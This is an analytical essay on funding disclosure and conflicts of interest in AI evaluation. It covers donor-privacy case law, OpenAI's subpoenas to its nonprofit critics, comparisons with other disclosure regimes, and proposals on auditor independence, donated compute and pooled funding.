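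Researchers have less freedom than these advisers, because they can't simply pick a number, reviewers may check their methods, and they have careers to protect. But concern for reputation may not solve the problem. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make conflicts of interest worse. Some laboratory studies do find that disclosure has benefits. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

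Disclosure is more promising when people can avoid the conflict. In some experiments, advisers who know they will have to disclose an incentive turn it down more often. Barrios and colleagues suggest that if journals required authors to publish their data agreements, researchers would be better able to resist companies' demands for a right of review. But people may instead restructure a financial tie so the rule no longer covers it. For example, an AI company that wants to stay off a nonprofit's donor schedule can pay the nonprofit for tests instead of giving it a grant.

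The effects of disclosure are less clear outside the laboratory. Early laws in Maine and West Virginia that required drug companies to report payments seem to have had little effect on what doctors prescribed, though these laws came before the searchable national database. In AI, the complaints about FrontierMath probably prompted Epoch to change its practices, but one case isn't enough to tell how often exposure has this effect.

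### Trust and trustworthiness

A disclosure rule succeeds if it brings how much people trust a piece of research closer to how much they should, which sometimes means lowering their trust.

Disclosure can lower trust in work that deserves it. Barrios and colleagues told participants that all the articles were of high quality and had passed peer review, but disclosure still lowered trust. A company's involvement makes much of the public doubt research, even if the company has a good reputation (Lab Manager's *Public Skeptical of Research If Tied to a Company*). Disclosure can also lower trust in people without conflicts. After the US payments database opened, surveys found lower trust in doctors even among patients whose own doctors had received no payments.

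Disclosure can also raise trust in work that doesn't deserve it. Cain points out that patients may think a doctor who mentions a drug company's funding is unusually honest or expert. Saying that a company waived its right to review a paper may be just as misleading. Barrios and colleagues describe leaked messages in which Uber executives discussed an academic's request for data for an independent, unpaid study. Some feared losing editorial control, but a senior employee saw little risk because "we also decide what data we share with him." A statement that Uber had no right to review the paper could have been true and made readers trust the study more, even though the company had chosen the data.

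Readers do better to examine the choices a funder could have influenced than to lower their trust by a fixed amount. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, gives examples such as which treatment the researchers used for comparison and which results they reported. For an AI evaluation, readers could ask who selected the tasks and whether the developer saw them in advance, but they would need more than the funder's name to answer these questions.

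### The evidence on AI research

No published experiment seems to have tested how disclosed funding affects readers' trust in AI research, and such experiments on think tanks appear rare too. The closest studies examined attitudes toward AI companies and models instead. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, used invented descriptions to test which features make people trust companies that develop AI. In *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of researchers, 55% said their view of a language model's benefits and risks would depend on whether a nonprofit or a for-profit organization made it. Among those who explained their answer, 59% preferred nonprofit or open-source models and 3% preferred commercial ones. These preferences about tools don't show how the same people would judge a company-funded paper.

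There is more evidence on disclosing the use of AI in writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which people trusted individuals and organizations less after they disclosed using AI. But *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which a disclosure increased trust, because without one readers speculated about who had written the text. Funding statements might work similarly. A reader who suspects that a company paid for an evaluation may be reassured to learn that it didn't, while one who assumed the evaluator was independent may be disappointed to learn otherwise.

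An experiment could test how disclosure affects trust by showing legislative staff the same AI evaluation with different funding statements. One version might name no funder, another the developer, and a third a foundation that owns the developer's shares. The researchers should also vary the quality of the evaluation. If disclosure reduced trust equally in good and bad evaluations, it would have made readers more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

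## Donor privacy and the case against forced disclosure

Disclosure can do harm even when readers interpret it sensibly. Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives $10,000 a year to a nonprofit that is suing the company. If the law made the nonprofit name its donors, the engineer might lose their job, and colleagues who heard about it might stop giving. The nonprofit would lose money even if its case against the company was sound.

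Bradley Smith's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, an article on the court case of that name, describes how a group called Accountable America used US campaign finance reports in 2008 to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors. The group threatened to publish their names and look into their lives if they kept giving. According to The New York Times, it hoped for "a chilling effect that will dry up contributions."

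Opponents of forced disclosure have three other objections. Small groups have few staff to do the paperwork. Critics can use a donor list to attack a group without answering its arguments. And donors who want privacy can switch to a channel that the rule doesn't cover, so the rule mainly exposes people who weren't trying to hide.

### The NAACP's membership lists

American courts take the first objection seriously because of *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). In 1956, Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organization, from the state for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over many of its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP offered to register but did not produce the records, so the court fined it $10,000. Within days it supplied almost all the other records but withheld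 the membership lists, and the court raised the fine to $100,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the fine. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and Alabama did not dispute this. Alabama argued that private citizens, not the state, were responsible for any harm. The Court replied that those citizens could act only after the state had forced the NAACP to disclose the names. It also found that the lists had little bearing on Alabama's stated purpose of establishing whether the NAACP did business there. The NAACP had already admitted its activities in the state.

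The NAACP did not object to naming its officers and employees. The people who run an organization therefore have a weaker claim to privacy under NAACP v. Alabama than the people who support it. A donor who provides most of an AI nonprofit's budget is hard to classify, because they hold no office but may have as much influence as someone who does.

### California's donor files

The current legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general their full tax returns, including Schedule B, which lists their major donors. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential.

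Two conservative charities refused to file their donors' names with California and sued. They had evidence of threats, including an online post in which a contractor at one charity's headquarters described how easy it would be to cut the chief executive's throat. They also showed that the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on its website, and that an expert witness could open hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address.

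The Court applied a test called "exacting scrutiny," which has three parts:

1. The disclosure must be substantially related to an important government interest.
2. That interest must be strong enough to justify the burden on people's freedom to associate.
3. The rule must be narrowly tailored. It need not be the least restrictive rule possible, but the government has to show why less intrusive methods wouldn't do.

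California's rule failed mainly on the third part. The Court agreed that preventing charity fraud was important, but the trial judge had not found "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting the form in advance had helped the state's enforcement work. Officials could request the form by subpoena or audit letter once they suspected a particular charity, but had never considered relying on those methods instead. The Court ruled six to three for the charities and held the requirement invalid for every charity.

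Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought charities should first have to show that disclosure would probably lead to threats, harassment or reprisals. She objected that the majority had protected donors as if they were NAACP members in the segregated South, even though many donors are happy to see their names on a building. This is a fair criticism of the ruling's breadth, but California had shown little benefit from collecting the names in advance, so even a small risk to donors was hard to justify.

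A Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 went further. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers, for the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of all its donors except those who gave through one webpage. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that the justices unanimously found that such a demand burdens freedom of association as soon as the state makes it, even if the state promises confidentiality. First Choice could therefore go straight to federal court, but the justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. The title of Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) suggests that the ruling could hinder investigators.

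These cases weaken, but don't rule out, a popular compromise in which groups report donors to an agency but not to the public. The Supreme Court said in 2021 that tax collection might raise different issues, and charities must still name their major donors to the IRS.

### Why election disclosure has mostly survived

Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure in elections, although it usually makes names public. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) upheld the reporting of campaign donors. *Citizens United* (2010), which let companies spend freely on elections, also upheld disclosure by groups that buy certain election advertisements. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court rejected a general challenge to publishing the names of people who sign referendum petitions.

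| Case | Names demanded | Who would see them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) | All of the NAACP's Alabama members | State officials | Struck down |
| *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) | Campaign donors | The public | Upheld |
| *Citizens United* (2010) | Funders of certain election advertisements | The public | Upheld |
| *Doe v. Reed* (2010) | Signers of referendum petitions | The public | Upheld in general |
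| *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) | Major donors to charities | State officials, in confidence | Struck down |
| *First Choice v. Davenport* (2026) | Most donors to one group | State investigators | Group can sue; legality undecided |

The main difference is that election reports have a clear use. Voters can learn who supports a candidate before they vote, and officials need donors' names to enforce contribution limits. Under *Buckley*, a group can also win an exemption by showing a "reasonable probability" that naming its contributors will expose them to threats, harassment or reprisals. The Court exempted the Socialist Workers Party from an Ohio disclosure law on this basis in 1982.

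AI research falls between elections and ordinary charity. A law requiring every AI nonprofit to file its donor list in case an official someday needed it would have the same weakness as California's. A rule for groups whose safety tests a government agency relies on would be easier to defend, because the agency would use the information. No Supreme Court decision settles either case. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so it doesn't stop a private journal, conference or foundation from requiring funding statements.

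### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI demanded funding information from nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure. Elon Musk was suing to stop the plan, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was behind some of the opposition. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a three-person group that had worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53.

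Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, with dates and amounts, and for its documents about OpenAI's governance. The Midas Project is a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, and it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded being asked whether Musk funded the group. OpenAI also asked Encode for its documents and communications about SB 53.

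OpenAI had a reasonable argument for asking about its critics' funding, since a rival's secret support would have been worth knowing about. Its attorney Ann O'Leary said the critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them" and whether their backers had stakes in OpenAI's competitors (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). A few months later, O'Leary signed the California form for the child-safety coalition whose emails barely mentioned that OpenAI was paying for it.

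Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the restructuring. Encode had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. The connection is real but distant, and Encode denied any ties to Musk. Another of OpenAI's suspicions was mistaken. The chair of one nonprofit lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, but the company's elderly owners had named it after the street's former name.

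In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI look into Musk's attempt to buy it said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery." Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that a magistrate judge then blocked, at least temporarily, further inquiries into the $97.4 billion bid and any part Meta had played in it. The order did not settle whether critics had to name their donors.

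The subpoenas burdened even groups that didn't hand everything over. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, but when Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute. Some people close to OpenAI were uneasy about the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great." Robert Ross, who had served on a commission advising OpenAI about its charitable work, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that they were "distressing."

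OpenAI could have asked each group whether Musk, Meta or anyone acting for them had given it money. That would have addressed its suspicion without a full donor list or records of lobbying on state bills. The First Amendment can apply even though OpenAI is a private company, because courts enforce subpoenas. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California protected a campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit on First Amendment grounds.

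Voluntary disclosure might not have spared the nonprofits from subpoenas. The San Francisco Foundation received one even though it says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. A published donor list would have been more convincing than a denial, but it wouldn't have satisfied OpenAI, which also wanted the foundation's documents about the restructuring.

### Funding maps and the truth of a claim

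In autumn 2026, both sides of the AI policy debate published accounts of who funds their opponents. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies backed organizations warning about AI's possible harms. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes donors, evaluators and subsidized journalists as one system that creates fear and then benefits from it. Critics of the industry traced the super PACs funded by AI investors and the people behind Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group that claimed to have $100 million (Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*).

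A funding map can be evidence that a group has an interest in what it says, but it can't show that what the group says is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and a nonprofit funded by a rival company's shareholders reports that it can. If the nonprofit would have said so whatever it found, the report is not evidence either way, and the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. The estimate should fall only if the nonprofit is more likely to make this claim when it is false than when it is true, and few biased groups are that unreliable.

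Maps can also show that sources are less independent of each other than they look. If ten groups warn about the same danger and one donor pays for all of them, a legislator shouldn't treat the warnings as ten separate opinions. Even if all ten groups are honest, the donor could have chosen them because they already agreed.

In its article, the Foundation for Freedom Online says that investors in AI companies also support the institutions that assess them. This is a reasonable concern, and Bak-Coleman raises it too. But the Foundation also criticizes METR because METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests AI models well.

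The same standard applies to critics of industry. The Tarbell Center, a journalism nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, publishes Transformer. That connection is a reason to examine which stories Transformer covers, but not to disbelieve its report on Innovation Council Action's directors, which relied on a public filing in Utah.

Funding maps are easiest to draw for groups that are already open. Critics of Coefficient Giving can find hundreds of connections in its grant databases, and METR's own statement about its staff's friendships at AI companies was used as evidence against it. Innovation Council Action names no donors, so there is much less to map. Voluntary disclosure can therefore put the more open side at a disadvantage. This is partly an argument for compulsory rules, which would apply to both sides.

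### Which objections survive

The fear of retaliation is a good reason to protect the privacy of individual donors who give modest amounts. A high disclosure threshold would protect an engineer who gives $10,000, and an exemption could protect larger donors to groups that face threats. *Buckley* lets new groups without a history of harassment rely on evidence of threats against similar organizations. Companies and large foundations have much less to fear. A rule that covered only institutions would keep individuals' gifts private, but it would also miss a billionaire who gave directly, so an exemption for very large personal gifts is harder to justify.

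Some donors also argue that anonymity protects research, since staff can't try to please a funder they don't know. This is a good argument when staff don't know who the funder is, but large donors usually talk to a group before giving it money, and then anonymity hides their identity only from the public.

The paperwork objection is weak against requiring a simple list of major funders, because charities already keep these records for their tax returns. It is much stronger against requiring them to trace money to its original source. A group like the Midas Project can't make a donor-advised fund reveal who recommended a grant, so the fund would have to report it. Broad demands for emails and other documents are an even heavier burden, as the subpoenas showed.

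No disclosure rule can stop people from using donor lists unfairly, but secrecy doesn't prevent unfair claims about donors either, because critics can guess at what isn't disclosed, as OpenAI did with Tesla Place.

The hardest objection to answer is that donors will switch to channels the rule doesn't cover. Donors who want to stay out of super PAC reports can already give through a 501(c)(4), and any rule that covers only one kind of gift or organization invites the same response. Legislators could extend the rule to more channels, but each extension would collect the names of more people who have nothing to do with the problem, making the rule harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

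## What a disclosure rule for AI research would need

A disclosure rule for AI research could copy from several existing regimes. The table lists medicine's two regimes, the journals' form and the US payments database, separately because they require different people to report.

| Regime | Who reports | What counts | Threshold | Look-through | Timing | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
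| Medical journals | Authors | Support for the work; other ties | None | No | With the article; covers 36 months | Nobody routinely | Left to journals |
| US medical payments | Drug and device companies | Cash and in-kind payments to clinicians and hospitals | $13.82 an item or $138.13 a year | Limited | By June 30 of the next year | Recipients; federal audits | $1,000 to $100,000 a payment, before inflation |
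| US think tanks | The think tank, if it chooses | Donations | Its own choice | No | Its own choice | Private raters | A low rating |
| US lobbying | Lobbying firms and employers of lobbyists | Lobbying income and spending | $3,500 a quarter per client | Only to funders who help direct the lobbying | Quarterly | Congressional offices | Fines; prison for corrupt violations |
| US super PACs | The committee | Cash and in-kind donations | $200 a year | Rarely | Monthly or quarterly | Federal Election Commission | Fines; prison for serious violations |
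| UK ownership register | The company | Ownership and control | More than 25%, or control | Yes | Within weeks of a change | The registrar | Fines or prison |
| US listed companies | The company and its large holders | Shares, executive pay, insiders' deals | 5% of a voting class; $120,000 for deals | To whoever can vote or sell the shares | Yearly, quarterly and after major events | Auditors and the SEC | Fines; prison for willful violations |
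| AI evaluators | The evaluator, if it chooses | Varies | Its own choice | Rarely | Its own choice | Nobody | None |

Only the two regimes that deal with ownership routinely look past an intermediary, and neither records gifts to charities.

### One gift under each regime

Suppose Elena owns 1% of Northgate AI, a listed company worth $100 billion. She recommends a $2 million grant from her donor-advised fund to Stillwater, a charity that tests AI models, including Northgate's. Stillwater raises $6 million in cash that year, counting the grant, and Northgate also gives it computing worth $500,000.

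Most of these regimes don't apply to Stillwater, so the next table assumes that lawmakers extended each one to AI evaluators and the companies they test.

| Regime | The $2 million grant | Elena's name | Elena's shares | The free computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journals | Fund's sponsor, no amount | No | No | Northgate's name, no amount |
| US medical payments | No | No | No | Yes, with a value |
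| Think tank with five stars | Fund's sponsor and amount | Optional | No | Unclear |
| US lobbying | No | No | No | No |
| US super PACs | Fund's sponsor and amount | No | No | Yes, at market price |
| UK ownership register | No | No | No, below 25% | No |
| US listed companies | No | No | No, below 5% | No |
| AI evaluators | Often the giver, sometimes the amount | Optional | No | Sometimes, rarely with a value |

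Someone with all these records would know that a sponsoring charity gave Stillwater $2 million and that Northgate gave it computing. Unless Stillwater volunteered Elena's name, they would not know that a third of its cash came from someone with $1 billion invested in Northgate. Even if they knew her name, they would have no public record of her shares.

Current law requires even less disclosure. The sponsoring charity's tax return would list the grant to Stillwater, but possibly not until almost two years later. Stillwater's own return would show $2 million from an unnamed contributor and might leave out the computing.

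### Independence terms in new AI laws

Recent AI laws and bills cover auditors' independence more than research funding. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't tie the auditor's pay to the results. The audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026, and penalties run from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, according to Linford & Co's *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026*.

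Stillwater could probably still audit Northgate under this law. Stillwater owns no Northgate shares, and the audit provisions don't mention an auditor's donors. Northgate could argue that the free computing is payment in kind for the audit, which the law seems to allow. A court might interpret "financial interest" more broadly, since the Act's list of definitions doesn't include the term.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists broadly bipartisan sponsors for the Illinois bill. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, supported the bill because it would stop companies from grading "their own homework." Chris Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI now focuses on passing a series of similar state laws. Leading the Future, the super PAC network funded partly by OpenAI's president, wants a national law that would override state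 ones.

New York and California removed audit requirements from their AI safety bills, according to the memo *LawAI Research Notes II*. Developers in those states have to describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). California's AB 1405 would generally bar registered AI auditors from auditing companies in which they have a financial interest (California Legislature's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*).

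In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would also require a form of outside audit. Its supporters include two Republican and two Democratic representatives, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if accreditation became compulsory. The Foundation for Freedom Online opposes mandatory evaluators altogether because it expects them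 to be partisan experts posing as neutral ones.

### Who should report

No single party in the Stillwater case has all the relevant information. Stillwater knows what it received, the sponsoring charity knows who recommended the grant, and Northgate knows how much computing it gave away. Individual testers know whether they own Northgate shares.

A workable rule would require AI companies to report what they give to evaluators and academics, evaluators to publish their main funders, and authors to declare personal ties in each paper or test report. Researchers could then compare the companies' reports with the recipients' disclosures, as they do in medicine. For any large grant from a donor-advised fund, the fund's sponsor would have to give the evaluator the name of whoever recommended it, so that the evaluator could publish the name.

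The threshold for naming individual donors could be 5% of the evaluator's yearly income or $100,000, whichever is higher. For Stillwater that would be $300,000, so Elena's name would be public but the name of an engineer who gave $10,000 would not. The threshold would have to apply to each person's total gifts over the year. Otherwise, Elena could avoid being named by recommending eight grants of $250,000.

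To survive a First Amendment challenge, a government disclosure rule might have to cover only evaluators whose work regulators rely on. Journals and conferences could apply the same rule more widely.

### How to value free computing

"$500,000 of free computing" could mean at least three things: the list price, Northgate's cost of providing it, or what Stillwater would otherwise have spent. If Northgate's cost was $150,000 and Stillwater would have bought only $200,000 worth, three honest reports could give very different figures.

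A disclosure rule should value the model access a company donates to an evaluator at list price, because outsiders can check that price. US election law similarly values donated goods and services at their usual market price. List price may exaggerate the benefit to the evaluator, so the evaluator should also disclose how much computing it used and how much of that went to research other than testing the company's models. An unreleased model has no list price, but the company could use the price of its most similar public model.

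Some AI groups already disclose part of this information. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* promises to mention free computing credits in any research that uses them, but does not promise to give their value. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for computing. If an AI company had given Epoch the same computing for free, the page might not have shown an amount.

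### Whether funders must declare their AI shares

The strongest case for a new requirement is for disclosing donors' shares, because none of the existing regimes would connect Elena's investment with her grant. This gap may soon matter more, because nonprofits are already preparing for gifts of Anthropic wealth, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

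An evaluator could ask each donor above the threshold whether they own more than, say, $1 million of shares in any company it tests or in that company's direct competitors. It would publish the answer and a broad range for the shares' value, such as "more than $100 million." Shares held through a diversified fund wouldn't count, and donors wouldn't have to list all their investments, which would be intrusive and mostly irrelevant. The evaluator couldn't verify the answers, but a lawsuit or securities filing could later expose a donor who lied.

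Competitors matter because a shareholder in one AI company can gain from a harsh report on another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives the example of Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic influences Goodfire's work. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and argues that it lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

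Transluce has some of the most detailed rules on industry money. It owns no shares in AI developers, and it publishes the proportion of its revenue that comes from their employees. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% and OpenAI employees 6%. These figures would not include a grant from Elena, who is an investor, or a gift from a founder who had just left the company.

Funders could also disclose their AI holdings themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, published before it became Coefficient Giving, covers conflicts in investigating and recommending grants. If a funder listed its AI holdings next to its grants database, its grantees wouldn't each have to ask about them.

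### Confidentiality clauses

A disclosure rule would be useless if contracts could override it. Epoch, for example, could not name OpenAI as FrontierMath's sponsor without the company's permission. A company has good reasons to keep a model's design, security weaknesses and release date secret, but much less reason to hide that it paid for a test.

The rule could prohibit keeping five facts confidential after publication: who paid, how much, what in-kind support they gave, whether they could review or redact the findings, and whether they saw the test questions. An evaluator that tested an unreleased model could wait until its release to disclose these facts. If the company canceled the model, the evaluator would have to disclose them within a year.

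Parts of this have precedents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard contract terms and reports that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. In Illinois, a developer can redact an audit report to protect trade secrets or security, but must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

### Who checks

Even the Illinois law gives officials limited means of checking. The developer must keep a copy of the unredacted audit report, but no state body has an explicit right to see it, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law does exempt unredacted reports held by state officials from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of them.

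Government guidance for evaluators contains little about funding. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators "signal any potential conflicts of interest." The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from ten governments, explains how to choose, run and debug automated tests but has no section on funding.

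Accreditation would give someone the power to act on a bad disclosure. A New York State Senate bill would accredit outside verifiers only if they could manage conflicts of interest, and would let a state office revoke it. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. Many of them work for groups that test AI models, so they are proposing supervision of their own field, though they could also benefit from rules that require more audits.

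### When disclosure is too weak

Disclosure works best when readers can take a conflict of interest into account or choose another source. When a regulator relies on the only test of an unreleased model, disclosure is too weak, and the rule has to limit the conflict itself.

Recusal is one option, suited to personal ties. Transluce doesn't let people evaluate a developer if they work for it or if they, their spouse or a dependent has a significant financial interest in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts take part if they disclosed their shares. Many people with the necessary skills own such shares, and those who have left a private company may be unable to sell quickly.

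Recusal rules also need to cover past and future jobs. AEF-1's checklist covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman found that METR answered "no" to the checklist's employment question in its assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job there. Scientific journals' rules commonly cover several years of past ties.

A cap on the share of fees from any one client is a suitable way to limit an evaluator's dependence on its clients. Brundage and colleagues cite caps of 10% or 15% for audit firms in other industries, but warn that these may be too strict for AI. An evaluator paid equally by all six companies in the White House agreement would get 16.7% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven clients to meet a 15% cap and at least ten to meet a 10% cap.

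Neither recusal nor a client cap would address Elena's grant. Stillwater could recuse its whole staff only by declining the test, and a cap on money from AI developers wouldn't count her grant. The rule could instead limit how much of an evaluator's budget may come from people with large holdings in a company it tests. Stillwater would then have to find other donors or let another group test Northgate.

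Pooled funding would stop AI companies from choosing and directly paying their own evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their AI capital spending, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a shared fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and rotate the assessors. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices and might be eligible for such money. Anthropic also favors pooled funding in principle.

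A fund could also buy computing for evaluators at list price, which would replace Northgate's gift with a recorded payment. Elena could still support Stillwater. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on which works best.

### The cost to small groups

A small charity could publish a list of its major funders with little effort, but it would find accreditation and compulsory rotation much harder. A new evaluator often has only one client, so a 15% cap on income from any one client would shut it out of the market, while a firm the size of Accenture could meet the cap easily. Strict rules could therefore leave AI testing to large consulting firms that have other business with AI companies.

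Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an AI evaluation company, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that being purely independent is "nearly impossible" because the field is still undeveloped. This supports phasing in caps, perhaps over an evaluator's first three years, but it doesn't justify hiding who the client is.

Payer reporting would put most of the work on AI companies, which have lawyers and accounting systems. A short form would also help. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the medical journals' policy on conflicts is about one. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 still misses recent jobs and pending offers. Groups with yearly income under $500,000 could file just a list of funders, unless a company or regulator used their tests to show that a model was safe.
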